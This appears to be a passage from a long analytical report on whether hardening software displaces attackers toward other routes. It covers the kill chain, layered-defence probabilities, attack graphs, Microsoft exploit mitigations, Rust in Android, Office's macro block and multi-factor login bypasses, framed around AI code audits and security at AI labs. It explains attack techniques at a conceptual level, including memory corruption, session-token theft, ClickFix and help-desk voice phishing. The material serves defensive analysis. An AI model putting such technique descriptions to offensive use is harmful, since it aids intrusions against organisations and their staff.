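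2. In weaponization, the intruder packs an exploit and a remote-control program into something like a PDF file.
3. Delivery gets the file to the victim, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation runs the intruder's code, usually through a software flaw but sometimes by tricking the user.
5. Installation puts a backdoor on the machine so that the intruder can return.
6. Command and control connects the backdoor to a server that the intruder operates.
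7. Actions on objectives are whatever the intruder came for, such as copying files.

An intruder must complete all seven phases, so, in the paper's words, "just one mitigation breaks the chain". Fixing flaws in code mostly affects the exploitation phase. Defenders can stop the other phases with different tools, such as email filters or firewalls that block connections to suspicious servers.

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference. The attached PDF used a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A similar email arrived the next day, and the defenders blocked it because they recognised the exploit and backdoor from the first.

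On 23 March the intruders sent a PowerPoint file, under the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup", that used a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. But they sent it through an internet address they had used on 4 March, and they reused their backdoor and the encryption method that hid the contents. The company stopped the attack before Microsoft released a patch on 12 May.

The intruders had replaced one software flaw with another, the easiest kind of displacement, but they failed because the rest of their attack path had not changed. The case is only an illustration, chosen by the people whose method it supports. A better-resourced group could have rebuilt everything at once and might have got through. But Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, so forcing them to change every phase makes each attempt more expensive.

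### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a whole attack path succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose a caller has a 50% chance of getting a login from a company's help desk, then a 40% chance of reaching the server with its design files, and then a 30% chance of copying them out unnoticed. The chance of a theft is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If the defender halves any one of these chances, the total falls to 3%, whether that step was the strongest or the weakest, which is the opposite of the weakest-link result.

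Uneven protection can be an advantage when attackers must pass every layer. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attacks, while a pair with the same average failure rate, in which one layer always fails and the other never does, lets through none. The defender can then concentrate on one layer, but should try to protect routes evenly when attackers can choose among them.

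Lohn also asks what happens when AI lets attackers make many different attempts. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, and the attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. Keeping the chance that low against five million attempts would take 27 layers. Lohn finds this encouraging, because a millionfold increase in attempts requires less than three times as many layers.

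### When layers fail together

The 27 layers have to be independent, meaning that an attacker who gets through one is no more likely to get through the next. The product formula is always correct if each *p* is the chance of passing a layer given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. But defenders usually test each layer separately and multiply the results, which works only if the layers share no weakness.

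Suppose a company has three layers of defence, and tests show that each fails 10% of the time. Multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail. Now suppose that in 5% of attacks the intruder gets hold of an administrator's account that can switch off all three layers, and that this accounts for half of each layer's failures. The tests would still show a 10% failure rate for each layer, but the chance of a breach would be slightly over 5%, about 50 times the figure from multiplying.

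More layers don't help against a weakness they all share. If one attempt in a million gets past everything through a shared fault, five million independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success, whether the company has 27 layers or 100. Layers can share an administrator's account, a supplier, an operating system or an employee with too much access. An AI code audit could find some shared faults in software, but a bribed administrator would get around all the audited layers at once.

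Attackers can also learn from failure. Lohn considers an intruder who keeps trying each layer until it breaks, after which it stays broken. The expected number of failed attempts is then *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*, so each extra layer adds a fixed number of attempts instead of multiplying the difficulty as before. An intruder with unlimited patience always succeeds unless someone notices.

The outcome therefore depends on detection. In Lohn's example, a target has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt and throwing the intruder out. Even if 100,000 such intruders try, there is less than a 5% chance that any of them gets through all 15 layers. This assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching someone, which is realistic for a stolen password but less so for a bribed employee nobody has discovered.

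### Routes and steps in one graph

A theft usually involves both choices and required steps, and Schneier's attack trees can represent both. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, with the ways of achieving it below. The cost of the attack is that of the cheapest option where the attacker has a choice, and the sum of the steps' costs where all of them are required.

The same information can be drawn as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a position the attacker can reach, such as an ordinary account or the file server, and each line is a step with a cost. An attack path leads from outside to the goal, and the attacker takes the cheapest one.

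Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network through a software flaw for $40,000, or through a call to the help desk for $10,000. From there the attacker can reach the file server through another flaw for $30,000, or by bribing an administrator for $80,000. Copying the files out costs $20,000. The defender can make one of these steps $70,000 more expensive:

| Step the defender hardens | Cheapest path afterwards | Cost of that path |
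|---|---|---|
| None | Phone call, server flaw, copying | $60,000 |
| Entry flaw | Phone call, server flaw, copying | $60,000 |
| Phone call | Entry flaw, server flaw, copying | $90,000 |
| Server flaw | Phone call, bribe, copying | $110,000 |
| Copying | Phone call, server flaw, copying | $130,000 |

Hardening the entry flaw achieves nothing, because the attacker was going to phone anyway. Hardening the flaw near the server raises the cost by $50,000, even though the attacker switches to bribery. Only hardening the copying step gives full value for money, since every path needs that step and the attacker has no substitute for it. So the value of fixing a software flaw depends on where the flaw is and what else the attacker could use to do the same job.

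Choosing what to harden becomes difficult when the graph is large, because each change may send the attacker along a different path. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, studied this problem in general form. One side has a limited budget for lengthening or destroying the links in a network, and wants to make the shortest route through it as long as possible. In computer security the defender does the lengthening and the intruder looks for the route:

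max over defences, min over attack paths, of Σ (*c*ₖ + *d*ₖ*x*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the original cost of step *k*, *d*ₖ is the cost that hardening would add, and *x*ₖ is 1 if the defender hardens that step and 0 if not. The sum covers the steps on the path the attacker chooses. Israeli and Wood developed algorithms that find the best set of steps to harden without trying every combination.

The calculation depends on a complete attack tree and accurate costs, but Schneier admits that whoever draws the tree may forget an attack. If the missing attack opens a path cheaper than any in the tree, the defender will think the system safer than it is. Omitting a more expensive path makes no difference until the defender hardens the cheaper ones. The costs are also guesses, especially for bribery, on which few companies have any data.

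The graph can also represent probabilities. If each step has a length of −ln *p*, where *p* is its chance of success, adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the one most likely to succeed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", because an attacker needs to complete every step on any one of many paths.

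The weakest-link view is less accurate when an attacker can try several paths. Suppose one path has a 20% chance of success and another, independent path has a 10% chance. An attacker who can try only one will choose the first, so closing the second changes nothing. An attacker who can try both succeeds 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), and closing the second path lowers that to 20%. A state service has the staff to make several attempts, so a lab may gain something by fixing its code even when its people are easier to attack.

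## Exploit mitigations and where attackers went, 2003–2018

From 2003 onward, Microsoft and other software makers added exploit mitigations to their products. These defences leave a flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. Attackers changed their methods several times, but mostly they moved from one kind of software flaw to another. Security specialists often say instead that mitigations pushed attackers toward deceiving people, which would make this period the closest precedent in computing for the worry about AI audits.

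### How a memory error gives an attacker control

A running program keeps its data in memory alongside addresses that determine which instructions the processor runs next. For example, when a program calls a function (a self-contained piece of code), it stores a return address so that it can resume where it left off. C and C++ don't check that data fits in the space available, so an overlong input, such as a 500-character name, may overwrite the return address and make the program jump to wherever the attacker wants.

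Other memory errors come from using memory at the wrong time. In a use-after-free, the program frees a piece of memory but keeps using its address. If an attacker's data has since filled that space, the program uses it as if it were the original data.

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) breaks a memory-corruption attack into six steps. The attacker makes an address invalid, then gets the program to use it to change something important, such as a return address. The attacker must also know which new address to put there, get the program to jump to it, and have useful code at that address. Most mitigations block one of these steps without fixing the programmer's mistake.

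### Five mitigations and the responses to them

A stack canary is a random number the program places between a function's data and its return address. The program checks the number before the function returns, and stops if an overflow has changed it. *Welcome to BlueHat Shanghai* (Doerr, 2019) dates Microsoft's introduction of its version to 2003. Canaries blocked the simplest overflows, but don't stop an attacker who can write directly to a chosen address or corrupt another part of memory.

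Attackers shifted from corrupting the stack, the area of memory that holds return addresses, to exploiting other errors. In 2007, stack corruption accounted for 54.2% of the exploited Microsoft flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. By 2013 its share was 5.0%, and use-after-free errors had become more common among exploited flaws. Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* for late 2013, which gives these figures, adds that better tools for finding overflows may also explain the fall.

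Non-executable memory, which Microsoft added to Windows in 2004, stops the processor from running anything stored as data. Attackers could no longer send in their own instructions and jump to them. They responded with code reuse, which strings together fragments of the program's own code to do something the programmer never intended.

Address randomisation, which arrived with Windows Vista in 2007, loads code and data at unpredictable places, so the attacker doesn't know where those fragments are. Before Windows 8, a 64-bit program's code could start at any of 256 positions. Windows 8 raised that to 524,288 for some components. Attackers looked for components whose makers hadn't turned randomisation on, or for an information leak, a flaw that reveals an address. Matt Miller, a Microsoft engineer, wrote in Microsoft's *Software defense* (2013) that needing a leak gives attackers "another costly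 check box".

An information leak can turn a one-in-half-a-million guess at a memory address into a near certainty. Szekeres and colleagues warn that attackers can convert any memory corruption error into a leak, so a single flaw may be enough to defeat randomisation and then take control. This is a small example of defensive layers that share a weakness.

A sandbox limits what an attacker can do after taking over a program. For instance, the part of a browser that displays web pages may have no access to the user's files. An attacker who wants those files needs another flaw to escape the sandbox, so attackers began combining exploits into chains.

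Before a program jumps to an address held in memory, a mitigation called control-flow integrity checks whether the original code allows that destination. Microsoft released a version called Control Flow Guard in 2014. Attackers can get around such checks with a data-only attack, which diverts no jumps. For example, it might change the stored value that records whether a user is an administrator.

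*SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) traces the same progression from code injection to code reuse to data-only attacks. The paper argues that mitigations often fail because their designers assume too much about how attackers will behave or where the software will run. For instance, researchers took more than a decade to show that randomising code could not by itself stop code reuse.

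### What the mitigations cost attackers

Mark Dowd, founder of Azimuth Security, estimated in a 2017 talk that an attacker could once build a working exploit for Internet Explorer 6 or 7 within a week. By Internet Explorer 11, with all the newer protections, building one took about two to four weeks. According to the news site Threatpost, Dowd said that sandboxes had added the most time and that useful flaws had also become harder to find.

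This is Dowd's estimate alone, though he had spent a career writing exploits. An increase from one week to four could ruin a criminal business with thin margins, but it would matter little to an intelligence service that has months to prepare.

Counts of exploited flaws suggest the same difference between attackers. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* covers flaws in the company's products that let an attacker run code remotely, and groups them by when the first known exploit appeared. The zero-day figure for 2010 below is what remains after subtracting the other two groups from the total:

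| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch (zero-day) | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 |
| More than 30 days after the patch | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

The number of flaws first exploited after being patched fell by 87%, from 53 to 7, but zero-days fell by only 24%. Capable attackers are the main users of zero-days. Microsoft also studied 16 flaws in various products whose exploits were discovered between January 2012 and February 2014, and found that nine first appeared in attacks on specific targets. Only two ever reached the kits that ordinary criminals used, several months after the patches. The mitigations, together with faster patching, therefore seem to have hindered ordinary criminals much more than spies. The counts also omit undetected zero-days.

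In a 2019 talk, Miller said that the number of Microsoft flaws with known exploits had fallen steadily since 2010, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019) reports that attackers had exploited 2–3% of patched flaws within 30 days in recent years. That percentage is low partly because Microsoft was patching more flaws every year. A report on MacSurfer about the talk adds that 90% of the zero-days used against Microsoft products in 2018 appeared in targeted attacks, and that the rest came from people experimenting.

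Miller also found that only about 40% of Windows zero-days from 2015 to 2019 worked against the newest version of Windows, according to Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version*. Newer mitigations were a common reason the others failed, but attackers could still use those exploits on anyone who hadn't upgraded.

### From worms to Flash

Between about 2003 and 2018, attackers made five large moves, and four of them stayed within software:

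| Move | Main period | Kind of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| From network worms to browsers and documents | 2000s | Within software |
| From stack overflows to use-after-free errors | 2007–2013 | Within software |
| From memory errors to flaws in Java | 2010–2013 | Within software |
| From Java to Flash | 2013–2015 | Within software |
| From exploit kits to macros and phishing | 2014–2017 | Out of software, to people |

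Worms such as Nimda and Sasser spread between computers by themselves. Miller credited their decline to defences including non-executable memory, address randomisation and the firewall that Microsoft switched on by default in Windows XP. Attackers increasingly targeted flaws in the programs that display web pages and attachments, which a firewall can't stop users from opening. Their motives also changed. Many early worms were designed to disrupt networks, but an attacker who wants money has reasons to prefer an infection that goes unnoticed.

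Exploit kits turned browser attacks into a trade. A kit is a package of exploits that a criminal rents or buys and installs on a website, where it tries to infect every visitor whose software is out of date. Kits had existed since at least 2006, and in 2010 one called Blackhole became simple enough for novices to use.

The clearest case of mitigations pushing attackers toward other flaws occurred in these kits. In 2010, most of the kit attacks that Microsoft detected used memory errors. In 2013, Java, which many people had installed as a browser add-on, accounted for between 84.6% and 98.5% of detections each month. Many of the Java flaws were mistakes in the rules about what a web page's program may do, so random addresses and non-executable memory didn't block attacks that used them. Microsoft considers those two mitigations a likely reason for the change. The figures are shares of detections,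 so they don't show whether memory exploits became rarer or Java exploits became more common.

Java supplied seven of the ten most common individual exploits in late 2013 and none in early 2015, according to Anthe, Chrzan and colleagues (2015) in the *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*. In January 2014 Java began to require digital signatures on programs in web pages, and that September Internet Explorer began to block outdated copies of Java. The makers of exploit kits moved to Flash, an add-on for video and animation. All nine new kit exploits that Anthe and colleagues list for early 2015 used flaws in Flash. Some of the decline in Java exploits may be an artefact of how Microsoft counted them, because Internet Explorer 11 let security software block a malicious page before its Java exploit loaded, and Microsoft would then not have counted the exploit.

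Mitigations also changed which memory errors were worth looking for. The security company Duo, citing Miller's data, reports that use-after-free flaws in Microsoft products peaked between 2013 and 2015 and declined after Microsoft's browsers gained a defence against them, while several other types of memory error increased. These figures count flaws that Microsoft fixed, most of which attackers never exploited.

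### The end of the big kits and the return of macros

The market for exploit kits collapsed in 2016. The security company Trend Micro counted 27 million kit attacks in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). The leading kit, Angler, disappeared in June 2016, and two large rivals, Nuclear and Neutrino, shut down or withdrew from the open market within months.

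Many researchers thought that criminals had replaced the kits with deception, mainly through macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. Macro viruses were common in the 1990s but nearly vanished after Microsoft disabled macros by default. The new ones arrived by email and belong to the people route, because the attacker had to persuade the reader to switch macros back on. One document showed a blurred bank transaction, with an arrow pointing to the button that would supposedly make it readable.

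In an article on the website of Proofpoint, which sells email security, Ryan Olson of Palo Alto Networks said macro documents were "replacing a lot of what exploit kits used to do". Proofpoint's Patrick Wheeler said tricking people was much easier than exploiting a flaw. An analyst at the security firm Trustwave disagreed that deception was cheaper or easier, since it needs either research on the target or a network for sending spam.

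But macros returned two years before the exploit kits collapsed, so the collapse cannot have caused their return. Szappanos (2014), in *VBA is not dead!*, dates the new wave to the end of January 2014 and reports at least 75 variants by that summer. By December 2015, when the Angler kit was at its height, macro attacks had quadrupled within a year, as Weafer (2015) reports in *Macro Malware Is Back*.

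The best-known examples of the switch are also doubtful. According to the article on Proofpoint's website, kits were the main way to distribute Dridex, a program that steals banking details, and Locky, a form of ransomware, until both moved to email. But *Macro malware on the rise again* (Grooten, 2014) already names Dridex as malware that spread through macros. Locky also relied heavily on email before Angler disappeared. According to Biasini, a researcher at Cisco's Talos security group, Locky almost vanished when Necurs, a network of hijacked computers that sent enormous amounts of spam, went offline in June 2016.

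Email attacks became more common afterwards. Necurs returned after about three weeks, and Tom's Hardware's *Cisco Cybersecurity Report* (2017) describes exploit kits as fading while malicious spam revived. Microsoft also saw Locky rely more on spam after Neutrino declined. Phishing made up 29% of the malicious activity on public blacklists in 2017, about half as much as malware, according to *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019). In a collection of malware from company networks, *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found 1,370 malicious documents but only 158 samples that used a publicly known flaw. That collection is a snapshot, so it doesn't show what the senders had done before.

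### Arrests, updates and ransomware

Arrests explain part of the kits' collapse. Biasini reports that Russian police arrested about 50 people connected with banking malware called Lurk, and that the Angler kit disappeared within a week. Angler had accounted for more than 57% of recorded kit incidents in 2015. The timing doesn't match perfectly, though. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) notes that Angler's traffic had been dropping sharply since mid-May.

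Prices also suggest that criminals still wanted exploit kits. When Angler vanished, Neutrino's price doubled from $3,500, according to Loeb (2016). If mitigations had made kits useless, the surviving kits should have become cheaper. Microsoft's review of 2016, reproduced on the site Vulners, describes criminals switching to another kit as each became unavailable, so they were still attacking software.

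Arrests don't explain why the kits failed to recover. The business had probably become less profitable. After police caught Blackhole's author a few years earlier, competitors soon filled the gap, and Angler eventually surpassed Blackhole. Biasini expected competitors to fill the gap again, but in early 2017 kit traffic was still far below its 2015 level.

Faster updates may well have helped end the exploit kits. The kits mostly used flaws that already had patches, so they depended on people who hadn't updated. The security company Qualys found that users patched Flash about 40% faster in 2016 than in 2015. An AI audit is more like an update than a mitigation, because it leads to the removal of flaws. If faster updates did help end the kits, the episode is relevant to the effect of audits, though it is weaker evidence about mitigations.

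Mitigations also contributed to the decline of exploit kits. In April 2016 a kit used a Flash zero-day that failed against the newest version because Adobe had already strengthened its defences. Adobe's Peleus Uhley also credited Control Flow Guard with making use-after-free attacks harder, but said no single measure was responsible for the decline.

Adobe announced Flash's retirement in July 2017, more than a year after the Angler exploit kit disappeared and too late to have started the collapse of exploit kits. The announcement did give criminals less reason to build new ones.

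Ransomware, rather than displacement, may explain much of the growth in malicious email. It lets criminals make money from almost any infected computer, which makes every method of infection more profitable. Biasini estimated that users of the Angler exploit kit were earning about $60 million a year from ransomware, and in December 2016 the Cerber ransomware was spreading through both an exploit kit and spam. As with online card fraud, some of the new attacks would have occurred even if the old ones had continued.

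Changes in what is counted as malware can also look like displacement. In May 2014, Microsoft announced that mitigations were making exploits more expensive and that deceptive downloads had become a top threat in 95% of the 110 countries and regions it examined (Microsoft, 2014). Infections had risen from 5.6 to 17.8 per 1,000 computers in the last quarter of 2013, largely because Microsoft had added two deceptive programs to its list of malware and because ransomware had increased, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Security Report Shows Most Malware Infects by Deception*. Microsoft had known about one of those programs, Rotbrow, since 2011.

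### Did mitigations push attackers toward people?

Microsoft's own staff have made the claim repeatedly. Tim Rains wrote in the foreword to the report by Anthe and colleagues that attackers relied more on social engineering as flaws in operating systems became harder to find and exploit. The same foreword, however, describes ten years of change as "cumulative", because attackers had kept their old methods and added new ones. If they kept using exploits as well, this was expansion rather than displacement.

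Szappanos comes closest to observing the same criminals change methods. Ordinary criminals were already using exploits in Office documents when they added macros in 2014. But that spring, two old Word flaws were still more common than macros in the malicious documents that reached Szappanos's laboratory. Szappanos concluded that criminals who want to infect many people had never needed sophisticated exploits, which does not imply that exploits had become too difficult.

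Grooten suggests that security measures made it easier to deceive users. Programs had begun to disable so many features by default, sometimes even printing, that users got used to clicking a button to turn them back on. Macro attacks exploited that habit. Microsoft didn't begin blocking macros in files from the internet by default until 2022.

The period therefore supports the common claim only weakly. There is good evidence that mitigations moved attackers from one kind of software flaw to another. Broader hardening, including updates and restrictions on browser add-ons, plausibly led some criminals who run mass attacks to switch from exploit kits to email after 2016. Nobody measured how many switched, so the share displaced can't be compared with the shares for cars or payment cards.

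The evidence is even thinner for capable attackers. Anthe and colleagues profile STRONTIUM, an espionage group also known as Fancy Bear, which attacked governments and armed forces. In the first half of 2015 it sent phishing messages to several thousand people, and it might pursue one person for a year or more. It used the stolen email accounts to identify valuable targets, then attacked their computers, often with zero-days. STRONTIUM was already relying heavily on phishing while it could still get exploits, and it used the two methods at different steps of the same attack.

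## Memory-safe languages, blocked macros and stronger logins, 2019–2025

Three later hardening efforts are better documented than the exploit-kit years. Google began writing new parts of Android in a language that prevents most memory errors. Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet. Companies filtered email more strictly and added a second check to logins. Attackers adapted to all three, mostly by switching to methods close to the ones they already used.

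### Rust in Android

A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most memory mistakes, whereas exploit mitigations leave them in place. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program, rejects code that might use memory after freeing it. A running Rust program stops if it tries to write past the end of a list, so a 500-character name would cause an error instead of overwriting a return address. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in blocks marked "unsafe", for example to control hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

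Google used Rust mainly for new Android code instead of rewriting the existing code, and in 2025 its developers added slightly more Rust than C++. By Google's count, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. By 2025 the share had fallen below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

Memory flaws can also become a smaller share of the total because people find more flaws of other kinds, so flaws per line of code is a better measure. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of its Rust. The Rust estimate comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, so it could easily be several times too low. But even the top of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the estimate for C and C++. Researchers have also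 had less time to search the Rust code, most of which is only a few years old.

The single flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones that use Scudo, the component that allocates memory to programs on most Android devices. Scudo puts guard pages, which programs cannot write to, around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program before corrupting anything useful.

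This is defence in depth working as intended, because Scudo doesn't depend on the programmer having used Rust correctly. However, some manufacturers leave Scudo out, and Google is still trying to make it mandatory. Vander Stoep also argues that having fewer flaws strengthens every other layer, because attackers often combine several flaws to get past those layers. If an attack needs three separate flaws and the chance of finding each one halves, the chance of finding all three falls to an eighth of what it was.

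### Zero-days move to less protected software

Attackers never exploit most of the flaws that Google fixes in Android, so measuring the effect on attacks requires other data. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days across all products in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, but the targets have changed.

Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. A record 43 zero-days, or 48%, were in enterprise products, meaning software and devices sold mainly to companies. About half of those were in security and networking products. Zero-days in operating systems rose from 31 in 2024 to 39 in 2025.

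Even attackers who still targeted browsers looked for weaker components. In 2025, they escaped browser sandboxes through flaws in the operating system or in the software that runs the graphics chip. Charrier and colleagues found no new escape that relied only on the sandbox's own code. On phones, some attackers built the longer exploit chains already described, while others used a single flaw and accepted less access.

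One such attack used malicious images that reached Samsung phones through WhatsApp. A Samsung service that scans the user's pictures opened them with a C++ image library. The service had no sandbox, and the library lacked the checks on jumps that make memory errors harder to exploit. Scudo was present but didn't stop the attack. One memory error was enough to give the attacker every photo and video on the phone, although the victim probably had to tap the image first. Google hasn't confirmed that attackers used this flaw before a patch existed, but two of the 2025 zero-days worked under the same conditions.

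The Samsung library and Google's CrabbyAVIF both decode images. An attacker who can't exploit CrabbyAVIF may therefore find another decoder on the same phone that a different company wrote to a lower standard.

Memory errors still made up about 35% of the zero-days in 2025. Many enterprise devices had simpler flaws, such as command injection, in which a program takes text from an outsider and runs it as a command. Rust, a memory-safe language, doesn't prevent that mistake, so attackers who move from browsers to these devices can also avoid the protection such languages give.

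It is harder to say how much of this movement resulted from hardening. Zero-days in consumer products also rose, from 42 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, so attackers were adding targets as well as switching them. Company network devices also appeal to attackers because most can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops, so an intruder may go unnoticed for months. Spies might have moved to these devices even if browsers had remained easy to exploit.

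Undetected attacks could also distort the comparison. Google cautions that browser attackers may have become better at hiding, so the fall in browser zero-days could be smaller than it looks. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks is also too low, because those devices record so little.

A count of zero-days also misses any attacker who gave up exploits and began bribing staff, but the steady total makes a large-scale move away from software exploits unlikely. Groups linked to China used at least ten zero-days in 2025, twice as many as Google attributed to them in 2024. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups were in security products and edge devices. State espionage groups are the capable attackers that matter most to an AI lab, and they were still putting effort into software exploits.

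Companies that sell spyware to governments, by contrast, kept attacking phones and browsers and found new ways around the added protections. Their customers usually want to read a particular person's phone, and a flaw in a company firewall doesn't give them that access. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

### After Microsoft blocked macros

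Macros had been a mainstay of malicious email since 2014 because a reader could switch them on with one click. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block them by default in files from the internet. Office identifies these files by the Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to many of them. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the warning users now see, which has a button for learning more. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reports that people can still run the macro, but with several extra steps, and dates the start of the block to the end of April 2022.

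The email security company Proofpoint counted the campaigns that used each type of attachment before and after. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) gives these changes between October 2021 and June 2022:

| Type of attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
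| Disk images (ISO files) | Up over 150% |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | Up 1,675% |

Computer Weekly reported that the number of campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

A container file, such as a zip archive, holds other files. A disk image is a container that Windows can open as if it were a separate drive. When someone downloaded a disk image, Windows labelled the image but not the document inside it, so Office treated the document as a local file and the victim could enable its macros as before. Criminals could also use the container to deliver a shortcut that started their malware without a macro.

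Proofpoint's evidence is unusually good because the company tracked individual groups. Of the 15 groups that used disk images, more than half began doing so after January 2022, and at least ten groups began using shortcuts after February 2022. The group behind the Emotet malware, which had usually sent macro documents, started sending Excel add-ins and zipped shortcuts. The same offenders changed their methods to get around a new obstacle, which meets even police researchers' strict definition of displacement.

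Much of the change came before the block took full effect. Microsoft had announced a similar restriction on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021, so criminals had months of warning. Large groups also strongly affect the counts. A burst of Emotet campaigns probably caused a temporary rise in the older macros in March 2022.

The percentages aren't enough to calculate what share of the lost macro campaigns was replaced, because that depends on how common each method was at the start. A 175% increase in container and shortcut campaigns would have replaced all of them if there had initially been 38 such campaigns for every 100 macro campaigns, but only half if there had been 19.

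In November 2022 Microsoft fixed part of the problem that had made disk images useful to attackers, and the main criminal groups largely stopped using them too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023). The use of shortcut files had already peaked in June and September. Criminals also tried HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles the malware on the victim's computer. Its use surged between June and October 2022 and again in February 2023.

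From December 2022 several groups sent PDFs, often containing links to malware. Early in 2023 others turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose files can contain scripts. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, found that antivirus products were initially poor at detecting malicious OneNote files. One group, TA570, had relied almost entirely on macros before the block and later used as many as six methods in one month.

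By May 2023 macros had almost disappeared from Proofpoint's data, but no other method had replaced them for long. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes groups copying a new method within weeks or months of its first use. Defenders had to recognise each new method, but the constant changes also took up the criminals' time. Proofpoint thought only some of the more sophisticated groups had the resources to develop and test their own methods.

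In 2024 many criminals adopted a technique called ClickFix. A fake error message tells victims to fix a problem by copying and running a command. The command installs malware, which a macro used to do automatically. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* traces the technique to two groups early that year, before it spread widely. Malicious links connected with it increased nearly 400% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to SC Media's *ClickFix phishing links increased nearly 400% in 12 months, report says* (2025).

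Criminals kept targeting people, since both macro documents and ClickFix depend on persuading someone to run the attacker's code. In the second quarter of 2026, malware made up only 4–6% of harmful email attachments and similar payloads, and nearly all the rest tried to steal logins, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Microsoft describes a long decline in emailed malware, to which the macro block may have contributed, but so may anything that made stolen logins more valuable.

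### What attackers did about multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone, so a stolen or guessed password is not enough to log in. According to Microsoft (2025), modern versions reduce the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%.

Most attackers still kept guessing passwords. In Microsoft's data for April to June 2025, more than 97% of attacks on accounts were password guessing. Microsoft also analysed a guessing campaign against 12.2 million accounts and found that only 1.5% of the login attempts had the right password but failed the second check. It attributes the low figure to how few of the accounts had multi-factor login. An attacker who will take any account can keep looking for an unprotected one.

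An attacker who wants a particular company's data has to get past the second check, and one way to do that is to steal a session. After a login, the website gives the user's browser a token, which is data that proves the user has logged in. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without entering a password or a code. Malware on the user's computer can copy it, and so can a fake login page that passes everything the user types to the real site and intercepts the reply.

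Malware that stole tokens accounted for 2.4% of the account attacks Microsoft recorded, and fake pages of this kind for about 0.2%. These are shares of attempts, the great majority of which were automated guessing, so they are a poor guide to how many break-ins each method caused. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) warns that stolen tokens often still work after the user has logged out, and that using one may not trigger any alert from the multi-factor system.

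Attackers have also turned to accounts used by programs rather than people. A company's backup program, for example, may log in to its file storage every night with a secret key, with nobody there to type in a code. Microsoft reports that attackers are moving to such accounts as protection for human users improves, and that the accounts often have extensive rights and weak controls. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that some intruders steal keys and tokens from a software supplier and use them to enter its customers' systems. In this case, stronger logins for staff seem to have pushed some attackers toward suppliers and poorly managed settings, two of the routes that worry AI labs.

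### From email to the telephone

Email phishing started 22% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The share fell to 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Voice phishing reached 11% in 2025 and became the second most common way in, after exploits. Kutscher attributes the fall in email phishing to better automated controls and says that attackers switched to voice calls in response. It is harder for a filter to interrupt a conversation than to examine an email before an employee sees it.

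The callers also found ways around multi-factor login. A group that overlaps with Scattered Spider asked help desks to change employees' multi-factor settings as well as their passwords. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes how another group, UNC6040, phoned employees in the first half of 2025 and persuaded them to approve the attackers' version of a legitimate business application. Once an employee approves it, the attackers have access without having to defeat the login.

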